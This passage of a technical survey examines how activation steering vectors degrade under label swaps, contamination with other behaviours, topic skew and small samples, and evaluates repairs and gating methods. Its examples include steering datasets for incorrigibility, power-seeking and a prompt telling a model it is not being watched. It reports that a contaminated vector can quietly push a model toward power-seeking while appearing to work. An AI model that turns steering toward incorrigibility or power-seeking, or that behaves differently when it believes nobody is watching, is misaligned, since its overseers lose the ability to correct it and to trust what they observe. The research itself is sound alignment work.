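Of the changes Anderson and colleagues tested, replacing pairs with strings of random characters was the mildest, and it usually made little difference even when 40% of pairs were replaced. Let $m$ be the average activation of random text and $\varepsilon$ the fraction of pairs replaced. The averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ become $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon m$ and $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_- + \varepsilon m$. Subtracting them cancels $m$ and leaves $(1-\varepsilon)s$, which is shorter than $s$ but points the same way. As this predicts, the measured vectors got shorter and their cosine with the clean vector hardly changed.

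Swapping the positive and negative examples in a pair does more damage. A correct pair contributes $\delta$ on average, where $\delta$ is the true difference between the means, and a swapped pair contributes $-\delta$. If we swap a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, the expected vector is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta + \varepsilon\,(-\delta) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\delta.$$

With 20% of pairs swapped, the vector keeps 60% of its length. With 40% swapped it keeps 20%, and beyond 50% it reverses.

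Swapping some pairs shrinks the signal but not the sampling noise, because changing the sign of a random error doesn't change its size. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$ pairs is swapped, the resulting vector therefore aligns with $\delta$ about as well as one from $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean pairs. A set of 800 pairs is equivalent to 288 clean pairs when 20% are swapped, which is still plenty for most behaviours, but to only 32 when 40% are swapped.

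Anderson and colleagues found that swaps changed the vector's direction slightly and its length much more, and that steering weakened substantially once swaps passed 20%. They suggest that tuning the multiplier afterwards would almost entirely correct for this. At 20%, a multiplier 1.67 times larger restores the original steering strength, but at 40% it has to be five times larger, which also enlarges the noise fivefold.

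This derivation assumes that errors are equally likely in every pair, but real labelling mistakes are probably concentrated in the harder cases. In the earlier contrast set for cautious answers, money questions have difference $(1,0)$ and health questions have difference $(0,1)$. If each topic supplies half the pairs, swapping 20% of all pairs at random gives a mean difference of $(0.3,0.3)$, which has the right direction. If the same number of swaps all fall on health questions, the mean difference is $(0.5,0.1)$, which is 34 degrees off, and changing the multiplier can't correct the direction.

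### Examples of another behaviour

Errors also change the vector's direction when they all point the same way. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs shows some other behaviour with mean difference $u$, the expected vector is $(1-\varepsilon)\delta + \varepsilon u$. The table shows this effect for three combinations from the study, using the cosines Anderson and colleagues measured between the behaviours, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and both clean vectors set to length 1.

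| Intended behaviour | Injected behaviour | Cosine between them | Push along intended | Push along injected | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | Incorrigibility | −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 24° |
| Myopic reward | Power-seeking | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 24° |
| Coordinating with other AIs | Power-seeking | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 11° |

A clean vector pushes along the injected behaviour by an amount equal to the cosine between their directions. In the first row, contamination changes this amount from −0.67 to −0.17, so the contaminated vector suppresses incorrigibility much less than the clean one does. In the last row, the amount barely changes.

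In the experiments, when the two behaviours pointed in roughly opposite directions, contamination weakened the intended behaviour and strengthened the injected one. When the directions were similar, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and steering sometimes improved. In a minority of cases with Mistral and OLMo, the score for the injected behaviour did not rise.

This kind of contamination is easy to miss. In the second row, the vector still pushes towards myopia at two-thirds of its original strength, so someone who tested only for myopia might not notice that it now also pushes towards power-seeking. The corrupted vectors hardly changed scores on a 100-question knowledge test, so testing general ability didn't reveal the problem. Splitting the data into random halves wouldn't reveal it either.

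### Robust averages

A steering vector is the difference between two averages, so one possible repair is to make each average less sensitive to outliers. The most effective method Anderson and colleagues tried came from a 2022 paper by Lee and Valiant. It finds a central region around the ordinary mean, gives points outside it less weight the further out they lie, and averages again.

When the corruption was random text, the Lee–Valiant vector steered as well as the clean one up to 30% corruption. When the corruption was swapped labels, it nearly matched the clean vector except at 40%. It did so mostly by restoring the vector's length, since its direction stayed close to the corrupted vector's. It also worked well when the injected behaviour opposed the intended one, and had almost no effect on clean data.

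The repair method was unreliable when the two behaviours were similar. When wealth-seeking data was contaminated with power-seeking examples, the method apparently treated some genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers, and the repaired vector ended up closer to power-seeking than the unrepaired one.

Most of the other robust estimators did no better than the ordinary mean, and some detected no outliers at all. Anderson and colleagues suspect this is partly because the activations aren't Gaussian and partly because there are more dimensions than examples. For Gaussian-like data, the guarantees behind these methods require a number of examples at least proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 10% corruption, that is about 410,000 examples, ignoring the constant.

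Swapped examples are also hard to recognise by their distance from the mean when activations have many dimensions. Suppose a typical positive activation lies four times the length of $s$ from the positive mean. A negative activation with the wrong label lies $\sqrt{4^2+1^2} = 4.12$ lengths away, only 3% further. The behaviours in this study steer well, so their two sets may be further apart relative to their spread than in this example, which would make swapped examples easier to find.

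Taking the positive-minus-negative differences first and then their robust average usually removed less of the corruption than robustly averaging each side before subtracting. We might expect the opposite, because subtraction removes what the prompts share, and a swap moves a difference by $2s$ but an activation by only $s$.

### Skewed topics

A contrast set can produce the wrong steering vector even when every example is correct, if the examples share something besides the behaviour. Xenos and colleagues created this problem deliberately, using ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. In AxBench, a judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and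 the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

Xenos and colleagues tested several ways of computing the vector. Grand-mean centring subtracts the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean, whereas CAA subtracts the mean of a neutral set. With the skewed data, grand-mean centring's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. The topic therefore accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. Because they rescale vectors to length 1, at most 53% of any given steering strength could go toward the concept.

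Subtracting the component along the known topic direction returned the score to 0.583. This repaired all of the damage, which is good evidence that the topic caused it. But the repair requires knowing which topic to remove.

Contrastive covariance steering (CCS), the authors' own method, doesn't need topic labels. It uses examples of other concepts to find out which directions vary for reasons unrelated to the target. For each concept $c$, it computes the scatter $S_c$ of the activations around the grand mean, which includes both the spread within the concept and the distance of its mean from the grand mean. For a target concept $t$, it then forms

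$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}},$$

where $\bar S_{\text{other}}$ is the average scatter of the other concepts and $r$ sets how heavily to penalise it. CCS keeps the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions in which the target scatters most after the penalty, and projects the target's mean displacement onto them.

A two-dimensional example shows what $r$ does. Let the first coordinate carry the concept and the second the topic, and let the skewed target be displaced by $(1,1.6)$, which has a cosine of 0.85 with the topic. The target has variance 0.2 around its mean in both coordinates. The other concepts have scatter 0.2 along the concept coordinate and 4 along the topic coordinate, because they cover many topics. If we keep one direction ($k = 1$), the vector's cosine with the topic is:

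| Penalty $r$ | Cosine with the topic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

In the experiment, the CCS vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of its score on the balanced data.

The method relies on the other concepts varying along the confound. If they all had the same writing style and only the target's examples differed, the penalty would not cover style and the projection would leave it in. The projection can also remove part of the target if the other concepts are too closely related to it. In a separate test, five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. The average score peaked with 20 concepts and was lower with 50.

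The 46% loss applies to grand-mean centring, not to CAA, whose loss depends on what the negative set contains. If the positive and negative sets have the same skew, as matched pairs do, the topic's average contribution cancels, but if only the positive set is skewed, the full difference between the topics enters the vector. On ordinary AxBench data, with no planted skew, adding the projection improved CAA's score by 0.28 to 0.36 points and grand-mean centring's by 0.17 to 0.19, so even those contrast sets seem to contain a good deal worth removing.

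A confound can also come from the model's own behaviour. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong. Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector from activations on correct and incorrect answers, but the correct answers were all on entailments and the incorrect ones all on contradictions, and the vector captured the label.

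When they steered only on contradictions, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%. When they steered on entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called many of them contradictions. One remedy they propose is to balance correct and incorrect answers within each label. That is impossible for this model because it never answered a contradiction correctly, and reweighting the contrast set cannot supply the missing examples.

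### More examples

More data reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove a confound. Anderson and colleagues repeated part of their study with 8,068 training pairs instead of 800. The results varied much less between runs, but swapped labels and injected behaviours did about as much damage as before, and the Lee–Valiant method still repaired only part of the damage. The formula $(1-2\varepsilon)\delta$ predicts this because it doesn't depend on the sample size $n$.

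Bas and Novak varied the number of uncorrupted examples and tested each vector at multipliers from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low multipliers, while those from larger sets kept improving as the multiplier rose and kept the text coherent at higher settings. Performance improved in this way even though the raw gap between positive and negative activations shrank as the sets grew.

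We can use the theory of sampling error to predict the multiplier for a behaviour where the squared error from a single pair is 31 times the squared length of $\delta$. We inferred this value earlier for a behaviour that only just reached a cosine of 0.9 in Braun's resampling test.

| Pairs | Length of $s$, relative to $\delta$ | Sideways movement at multiplier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
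| 100 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.18 |

Sideways movement is movement perpendicular to $\delta$, measured in the same units as the second column. It is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so with ten times as many pairs, the multiplier can be about 3.2 times as large for the same sideways movement.

Bas and Novak's result agrees with this prediction but doesn't test it closely. They show the multiplier result for only one persona ("Vegan") and don't say how much the gap shrank. A closer test would plot the squared length of the vector against $1/n$. If sampling error explains the result, the points should fall on a straight line that reaches the true squared length at $1/n = 0$. Their full sets also combined only five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions each, so the 100 examples on each side were not independent. Adding questions averages out variation between questions,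 but any error from the peculiarities of the five prompts remains.

Other size comparisons found almost no effect. When *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cut its dataset to a quarter of its original size, one accuracy score fell from 54.3 to 53.0 and another measure fell from 87.2 to 87.1. The original set may have been larger than necessary. Braun found that vectors for the more steerable behaviours settled with fewer pairs, so the number at which further examples stop helping varies by behaviour.

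The choice of multiplier may matter too. In Bas and Novak's experiment, a larger set helped mainly at high multipliers, so a comparison at one moderate multiplier could miss the advantage.

### Choosing and weighting examples

We can also rely more on the better examples in an existing set. *Genesis Steering* ranks examples by how likely they are to have been in the model's training data, then builds a vector from the top 128 on each side of the contrast. For Tülu-3-8B, whose own training data was in the pool, these vectors steered better than vectors from random subsets of the same size. The number of examples therefore can't explain the difference, but vector length could. With the size of the shift controlled, the paper concludes only that the selected examples did at least as well as random ones.

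Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, keep every example but weight it by its estimated influence on the concept. An influence function estimates how a small amount of extra training on one example would change some measure of the model's behaviour. Their measure compares two completions of the same prompt, such as "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud" after a sentence about seeing something elegant and tall. For an example $z$, the score is

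$$I(z) = q^\top (G+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $q$ is the average direction in parameter space that favours completions with the concept. The last factor is the direction in which training on $z$ would move the parameters. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each parameter change would alter the model's predictions on reference text, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. An example scores highly if training on it would strengthen the concept and change little else.

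Dixon and colleagues compute a separate score at each layer and turn the scores into weights that sum to 1. They use the weights in two transport methods, Linear-AcT and LinEAS, the second of which fits the maps for all layers jointly. The weights are meant to favour clear examples of the concept, not to match the deployment distribution as density-ratio weights are.

The weights are so uneven that 1,000 examples had an effective sample size of 10 to 100 in the middle layers. At an effective size of 100, the heavily weighted examples would have to express the concept about 3.2 times as strongly as the average example for the weighted average to give as accurate a direction as a plain average of all 1,000. Weighting can still help if it removes a bias that a plain average would keep.

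The clearest gains were in reducing toxicity. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model classified as toxic and the accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 0.25. Without steering, 34.4% of Gemma-2-2B's responses were toxic and its MMLU score was 0.550. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 26.8% and 0.562.

| Model and method | Toxic, unweighted | Toxic, weighted | MMLU, unweighted | MMLU, weighted |
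|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Linear-AcT | 8.3% | 3.1% | 0.524 | 0.438 |
| Gemma, LinEAS | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Llama, Linear-AcT | 25.7% | 17.7% | 0.517 | 0.276 |
| Llama, LinEAS | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.554 | 0.554 |

Weighting reduced toxicity in all four cases. With Linear-AcT, it also damaged the model, and Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing. The results for LinEAS are more convincing because MMLU scores didn't change.

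Weighting can fail completely. When Dixon and colleagues steered Llama towards everyday objects such as balloons and churches, the object appeared in 25.1% of responses with unweighted Linear-AcT and 2.9% with the weighted version, slightly less than with no steering. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 39 to about 185,000, so the model could no longer write normally.

One experiment varied both the weighting and the number of pairs. Dixon and colleagues steered towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured the share of probability that the model gave to true answers. For Linear-AcT on Gemma, the results were:

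| | 32 pairs | 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| Weighted | 0.459 | 0.482 |

By this measure, weighting 32 pairs helped more than collecting another 992. On another measure, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first, the weighted method scored higher with 32 pairs (0.278 against 0.245) but about the same with 1,024 (0.255 against 0.256). With 817 questions, each share has a standard error of about 0.015, so the evidence for an advantage on this measure is modest.

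All these comparisons used the same nominal strength, but the size of the shift may have differed. If the examples with higher weights lie further along the concept, so does the weighted average, and it steers the model more strongly. Some of the gain may therefore come from stronger steering rather than a better direction, and so may some of the damage. Dixon and colleagues suggest comparing the methods at equal perplexity or equal capability. Another useful control would be to shuffle the weights among the examples, which would keep the effective sample size but remove any information in the scores.

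It is also unclear whether influence functions are necessary. Scoring each example by its projection onto a contrastive activation direction takes much less compute. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the influence scores, so the two methods rank the examples differently, but the experiments didn't include steering with weights from the projection scores.

### Untested combinations

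These studies tried each remedy mostly on the problem it was designed for.

| Remedy | Swapped labels | Another behaviour mixed in | Skewed topics | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | Damage remains | Damage remains | Untested | Allows stronger steering |
| Lee–Valiant average | Repairs most of the length | Works unless the behaviours are similar | Untested | Untested |
| CCS projection | Untested | Untested | Repairs most of the damage | Untested |
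| Influence weights | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helps in some tests |

We can guess at some of the missing results. A robust average relies on the majority being right. If 90% of examples come from one topic, it might treat the other 10% as outliers and make the skew worse. The CCS projection should suit contamination by another behaviour if that behaviour is among the concepts it penalises. But it requires a scatter matrix estimate for every concept, and Xenos and colleagues warn that these estimates become unstable with few examples.

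Influence weights could reduce the effect of swapped labels, since a mislabelled example should score poorly for the concept. However, the scores depend on a second contrast set, the paired completions, which a language model wrote. If those completions share a confound with the main set, the examples that show it most strongly will get more weight.

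## Tests on inputs unlike the contrast set

We can also keep the contrast set fixed and steer on different inputs. Researchers then measure either whether the vector still produces the target behaviour or whether it damages the model's other abilities. A vector that had no effect on the new inputs would fail the first test but show no damage on the second.

### Changing the instructions

Tan and colleagues tested the target behaviour in two chat models, Llama 2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, using 40 datasets, mostly of multiple-choice questions about personas and AI risks. For each dataset, they computed the difference in means from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining 50%.

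The researchers made the test prompts unfamiliar by adding an instruction while keeping the same type of question. For a dataset about surveillance, one version of the instruction began "You believe you are not being watched by humans" and another made the opposite claim. They put the instruction either in the system message, which sets the model's general role, or at the start of the user's message. Some vectors came from ordinary prompts and were tested on prompts where the user encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Others came from prompts whose system message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and were tested on prompts where the user's message did the opposite.

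The outcome was steerability, the slope of the average logit difference as the multiplier rises from −1.5 to 1.5. Behaviours that steered well on the original prompts usually steered well on the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the new instructions, especially for Qwen.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would still be 1 if the new instructions cut every slope by 80%. Tan and colleagues therefore also computed a vector from the new prompts, gave both vectors the same length, and divided the original vector's slope on the new prompts by the new vector's slope. If the slopes are 0.6 and 1.0, the ratio is 0.6, so the original vector achieves 60% of the effect of one built for those prompts. If both slopes are 0.3, the ratio is 1, which means the original vector transferred fully and the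 behaviour is hard to steer under those instructions.

This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions, but the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 with the difference in behaviour). The more an instruction changed the unsteered model's behaviour, the lower the cosine between the two vectors, and this relationship was stronger (correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen). In the covariate shift notation, the mean difference $\delta(x)$ depends on the instruction. This is awkward for steering, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

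All the test prompts kept the multiple-choice format, so they couldn't expose a vector that had partly encoded the answer token. For some datasets, bias towards particular answer tokens explained much of the variation in steerability between inputs. Suppose steering adds 1 logit for the behaviour and 1.5 logits for the letter B. Inputs whose matching answer is B then gain 2.5 logits, and those whose matching answer is A lose 0.5. The average gain is 1, but half the inputs are anti-steerable. Several of the less steerable datasets, including myopic reward, split into two clusters of inputs, and in some of them one cluster had negative steerability. An ordinary conversation has no answer letters to balance, and the test doesn't show what a vector with this bias would do there.

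Later work did more to confirm that results vary between inputs than to test transfer. Braun and colleagues steered held-out questions in the same format, so they didn't repeat the test with changed instructions. They list poor transfer among the weaknesses of steering vectors, but the evidence for it is still the 2024 study. However, the explanation has shifted from biases towards particular answer tokens to behaviours that lack a consistent direction.

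### Changing the model

Tan and colleagues also found that behaviours that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the new ones. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, a contrast set that works on one model should usually work on another.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the methods subtracts activations on negative examples from activations on positive ones, but two insert activations taken from examples. A function vector is made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that contain ten worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. It is then added to the model's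 activations on a prompt with no examples. A task vector is the activation after five worked examples, and it replaces the activation in the new prompt. If either method works, the model should perform about as well as it does with the examples in its prompt.

The table shows how many model-task pairs reached a given fraction of the accuracy the model gets from five real examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% |
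|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The "best" rows overestimate performance because they report the highest test score from a search over settings. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural feature that would predict failure and found none. Further training after pretraining made function vectors work better on average and task vectors work worse.

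The third method, DoLa, compares a model's final token probabilities with those from an earlier layer. Its original tests used only the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of that family's 7B model from 0.26 to 0.32, but it left Llama 3 8B unchanged at 0.32 and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39.

These failure rates are a good reason to repeat any test of a contrast set on the model that will be steered, though they don't carry over to CAA, which computes its vector differently. The results are compatible with the finding that behaviours rank similarly by steerability across models, since the ranking can be identical in two models even if one of them barely responds to steering.

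### Changing the task

Dalili and colleagues mainly tested whether steering damaged other abilities. They fitted COBRAS and earlier methods on TruthfulQA, then steered the models on other benchmarks. Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and TriviaQA used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, and the model only had to rank correct answers above a wrong one. The prompts for MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, began with five worked examples, so the format changed along with the subject.

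The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1-8B, in percent. SphericalSteer rotates each activation towards the difference-in-means direction without changing its length.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| CAA | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| ODESteer | 20.4 | 60.4 |
| SphericalSteer | 1.0 | 45.5 |
| COBRAS, without its gate | 1.3 | 48.5 |

Steering with CAA reduced the model's maths accuracy by two-thirds, even though CAA doesn't estimate a density ratio. Avoiding ratio estimation therefore doesn't protect a method from unfamiliar inputs. Computing a new direction for each activation didn't prevent the loss either, since ODESteer did only slightly better than CAA and COBRAS did much worse.

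Performance dropped more on GSM8K than on MMLU, probably because GSM8K requires a worked solution. The methods steer every generated token, so a small disturbance can cause an error at many points in the reasoning. The settings were chosen for performance on the original task, and weaker steering might have done less harm.

### The support gate

To limit this damage, COBRAS estimates how well the contrast set covers a prompt and steers less when coverage is poor. It records the activation $x$ at the last token of the prompt, scales it to length 1, and computes

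$$u(x) = -\log\left[\sum_j \varphi_j K(x,h_j^-)\;\sum_i \psi_i K(x,h_i^+)\right].$$

The first sum runs over the negative examples $h_j^-$ and the second over the positive ones $h_i^+$. The kernel $K$ shrinks with distance, and the weights $\varphi_j$ and $\psi_i$ come from the fitted transport between the two sets. A high $u$ means the prompt has little support.

The score multiplies the two sums, whereas a density ratio would divide them. Suppose one activation has sums of 0.2 and 0.1, and another has sums of $2\times10^{-9}$ and $1\times10^{-9}$. Both have a ratio of 2, but their products are 0.02 and $2\times10^{-18}$, so the product shows that the second activation is far from all the data and the ratio doesn't.

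The kernel is extremely narrow. An example at the typical distance between an activation and its fifth-nearest neighbour contributes a factor of only $e^{-128}$. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the nearest examples, and its numerical value means little by itself. COBRAS uses only its rank. It computes $u$ for a reference set of TruthfulQA prompts that are not part of the evaluation, and lets $r(x)$ be the fraction of them with a lower score than $x$. The gate then multiplies the steering strength by

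$$g(x) = \min\left(1,\;\frac{1-r(x)}{1-p}\right),$$

where the user chooses the percentile $p$. Prompts at or below that percentile get full steering. With $p = 0.7$, even the reference prompts get only 85% of full strength on average, so some loss on the original task is built in.

The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1-8B. "Separation" is the probability that a random prompt from the benchmark has a higher $u$ than a random TruthfulQA prompt, so 50% is chance. The remaining columns give the average gate at $p = 0.7$ and the accuracy, also in percent.

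| Benchmark | Separation | Average gate | Unsteered | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 83.8 | 49.9 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
| TriviaQA | 89.9 | 30.5 | 87.0 | 86.8 | 84.5 |
| GSM8K | 97.8 | 7.3 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 43.6 |
| MMLU | 100.0 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |

The gate detected the two benchmarks with a different prompt format almost perfectly. It detected Natural Questions, which shares TruthfulQA's instruction, with less confidence, and at $p = 0.9$ accuracy was furthest below the unsteered figure on that benchmark. Some of the gate's apparent ability to detect unfamiliar tasks may therefore come from detecting unfamiliar formatting.

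Calibrating the gate on familiar prompts also doesn't determine how it behaves on unfamiliar ones. Dalili and colleagues replaced distances along the sphere with Euclidean distances throughout COBRAS and recalibrated the gate at the same $p$. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on TruthfulQA, but from 49.5% to 15.1% on GSM8K.

### The nearest-neighbour gate

A simpler gate works with any steering method, because it needs no transport plan. It measures the distance $\rho(x)$ from the prompt's activation to its 32nd-nearest negative example and multiplies the steering shift by

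$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\rho(x)/\rho_{\text{ref}}\right)^{200}}.$$

The radius $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the 98th percentile of the same distance measured among the negative examples. The exponent of 200 makes the gate nearly binary, so steering drops from 88% of full strength for a prompt 1% inside the radius to 12% for a prompt 1% outside it.

With this gate, all four methods had an MMLU accuracy of 61.6%, the same as the unsteered model, and GSM8K accuracy between 47.3% and 49.5%. The gate lowered the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative by 1.8 points for SphericalSteer, 2.4 for CAA, 4.3 for ODESteer and 4.5 for COBRAS. These losses were between 9% and 22% of each method's improvement over the unsteered model, which is acceptable if the model can't do arithmetic without the gate.

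The trade is sensitive to the radius, and the right setting differed between models. On Llama, moving $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile raised COBRAS's TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%, so the 98th percentile was a sensible choice. On Mistral-7B, the same change raised the TruthfulQA score from 42.7% to 59.5% and left GSM8K accuracy at about 36%, so the 98th percentile had blocked most of the benefit.

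Dalili and colleagues attribute the sensitivity on Llama to a data mismatch. They compute the radius from activations recorded after a question and its answer, but apply the gate at the end of a question alone. The median TruthfulQA prompt is at the 96th percentile of the reference distances and the median GSM8K prompt is at the 99.2nd, which leaves a narrow range in which the gate can admit the first and exclude the second. The support gate avoids the mismatch by comparing prompts with prompts, and its GSM8K accuracy fell more gradually as $p$ rose.

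### Abstaining is not correcting

On MMLU the average gate was 0.0%, so the steered Llama behaved almost identically to the unsteered one. Its unchanged score shows that the gate detected that the prompts were unlike the contrast set, but provides no evidence that the TruthfulQA vector is safe or useful on them. Qwen2.5-7B had exactly its unsteered accuracy on all four benchmarks at every $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9, as we would expect if steering was almost entirely off there too.

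Natural Questions is more informative, because about half the steering remained and the target, truthful answers to factual questions, still makes sense. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when the gate let more steering through. A truthfulness vector can't supply facts that the model lacks, and if it favours cautious answers, it could make a short correct answer less probable. The fall shows that steering damaged the model's ability to pick out correct answers. To find out whether the steered model would repeat fewer misconceptions on new subjects, we would still need to test it on misconceptions outside TruthfulQA with steering left on.

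The gate can only shorten the shift, so it can't repair a wrong direction. If the contrast set for cautious answers covers only money, a gate that works perfectly will leave an answer about health unsteered. That prevents a shift in the wrong direction, but the user still doesn't get the caution steering was meant to provide. When steering is meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, an unsteered answer may be the failure the developer wanted to prevent.

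Steering can fail even on inputs that resemble the contrast set. In the tests by Braun and colleagues, the anti-steerable inputs came from the same datasets as the contrast sets, so a gate based on distance would presumably have let most of them through. Many vectors in the 2024 study kept working under new instructions, but a strict gate might have switched them off.

Running the gate on those altered prompts would measure both errors, because each prompt's gate value could be compared with its own steering effect. Another useful control would weaken steering on every prompt by the same factor, chosen to match the gate's average. If that preserved the other abilities equally well for the same loss on the target, there would be no benefit from the gate distinguishing between prompts. This seems unlikely on GSM8K, since the gate kept 85% of the steering on TruthfulQA and 7% on the maths problems,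 but it is less clear on Natural Questions.

### Limiting where the activation ends up

COBRAS's gate depends on the activation before steering. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) introduces IDS, which instead uses the largest multiplier that keeps the steered activation within the range of the positive examples.

IDS first separates prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour from prompts on which it doesn't, and records the activation at the last prompt token. This avoids recording activations at an answer letter and then steering at other positions. However, the prompts are no longer matched pairs, so the vector may include anything else that differs between the two groups. IDS then reduces the activations to the principal components that explain 40% of their variance, and measures the distance to the positive mean, adjusting for the spread in each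 direction. An activation counts as inside the positive distribution if it falls within the distance that contains 95% of the positive examples.

In one dimension, let the positive examples have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let the steering vector be $s = 2$. The upper limit is then about 2.96. A fixed multiplier would move every activation by the same amount, but here the multiplier is 1.98 for an activation at −1 and 0.48 for one at 2. An activation at 4 is above the limit, so its multiplier is −0.52, which moves it back down.

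But IDS doesn't abstain on unfamiliar inputs. An activation at −20 gets a multiplier of 11.5 because it is so far from the positive region. In two dimensions, the line along $s$ may miss the positive region, and IDS then moves the activation to the point on that line closest to the positive mean. With the positive mean at $(1,0)$, a standard deviation of 1 in both directions and $s = (2,0)$, an activation at $(-1,10)$ gets a multiplier of 1 and ends at $(1,10)$, still ten standard deviations from the mean. COBRAS's gate would probably have switched steering off. IDS also can't detect anything unusual in the 60% of the variance that it discards.

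Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six models but did not test it separately on unfamiliar inputs. In open-ended text, averaged over three datasets, IDS corrected a larger share of unwanted responses on every model than CAA with a multiplier of 1. On Llama 3.1-8B, IDS corrected 64% and CAA 33%, though IDS had slightly higher perplexity (4.60 against 4.13). A competing method, MERA, steers only when a probe's score crosses a threshold, but sometimes steered so hard that the text collapsed. On the refusal dataset, its perplexity for the same model was 27.5, compared with 5.4 for IDS.

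Moving an activation in among the positive examples still doesn't guarantee the behaviour. In one test, the positive examples were MMLU questions the model answered correctly, and the aim was to raise its accuracy. On Qwen-2.5-7B, IDS cut accuracy by 49% of its original value, while CAA with a multiplier of 1 corrected 7% of the wrong answers.

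## Comparisons of methods fitted to the same contrast set

If steering works by raising the density ratio, a more flexible estimate of that ratio should steer better than a crude one fitted to the same examples. Two papers test this by comparing ODESteer with CAA and linear probes on the same models and benchmarks. They reach different conclusions about how much the flexible estimate helps.

### ODESteer and its ablation

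Zhao and colleagues compared ODESteer with eight other methods on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured helpfulness by how often a reward model scored the steered answer higher than the unsteered one. They measured truthfulness by multiplying the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that a judge model rated true by the percentage it rated informative, because a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. They measured toxicity in continuations of toxic prompts. ODESteer had the best average in all twelve combinations of model and task. On Llama 3.1-8B, it raised the truthfulness score from 45.0 to 63.2, while CAA reached 51.7.

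An ablation on three of the models separates two possible reasons for the gain: ODESteer's nonlinear ratio and its use of multiple steps. It compares a linear probe, a single step along the gradient of the ratio, and the full method with ten steps. The table gives the truthfulness scores.

| Model | Linear probe | One nonlinear step | Ten nonlinear steps | Share of the gain from the nonlinear estimate |
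|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 | 87% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 88% |

Repeated steps add only 1.1 to 1.8 points. Using a higher-order solver to follow the curved path more accurately raised the scores by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. COBRAS also gained modestly when Dalili and colleagues took ten steps instead of one, with its truthfulness score rising by 3.9 points on Llama, 1.5 on Falcon and 0.4 on Mistral.

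The larger part of ODESteer's gain, 7.7 points on Llama, could come from its polynomial features, its rescaling of activations, or both. ODESteer scales each activation to length 1 before computing its features, so its estimated ratio depends only on the activation's direction, and the ratio's gradient is always perpendicular to the activation. The same would be true of a linear probe fitted to rescaled activations, and its steering direction would also vary from one activation to the next. The ablation doesn't include such a probe, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

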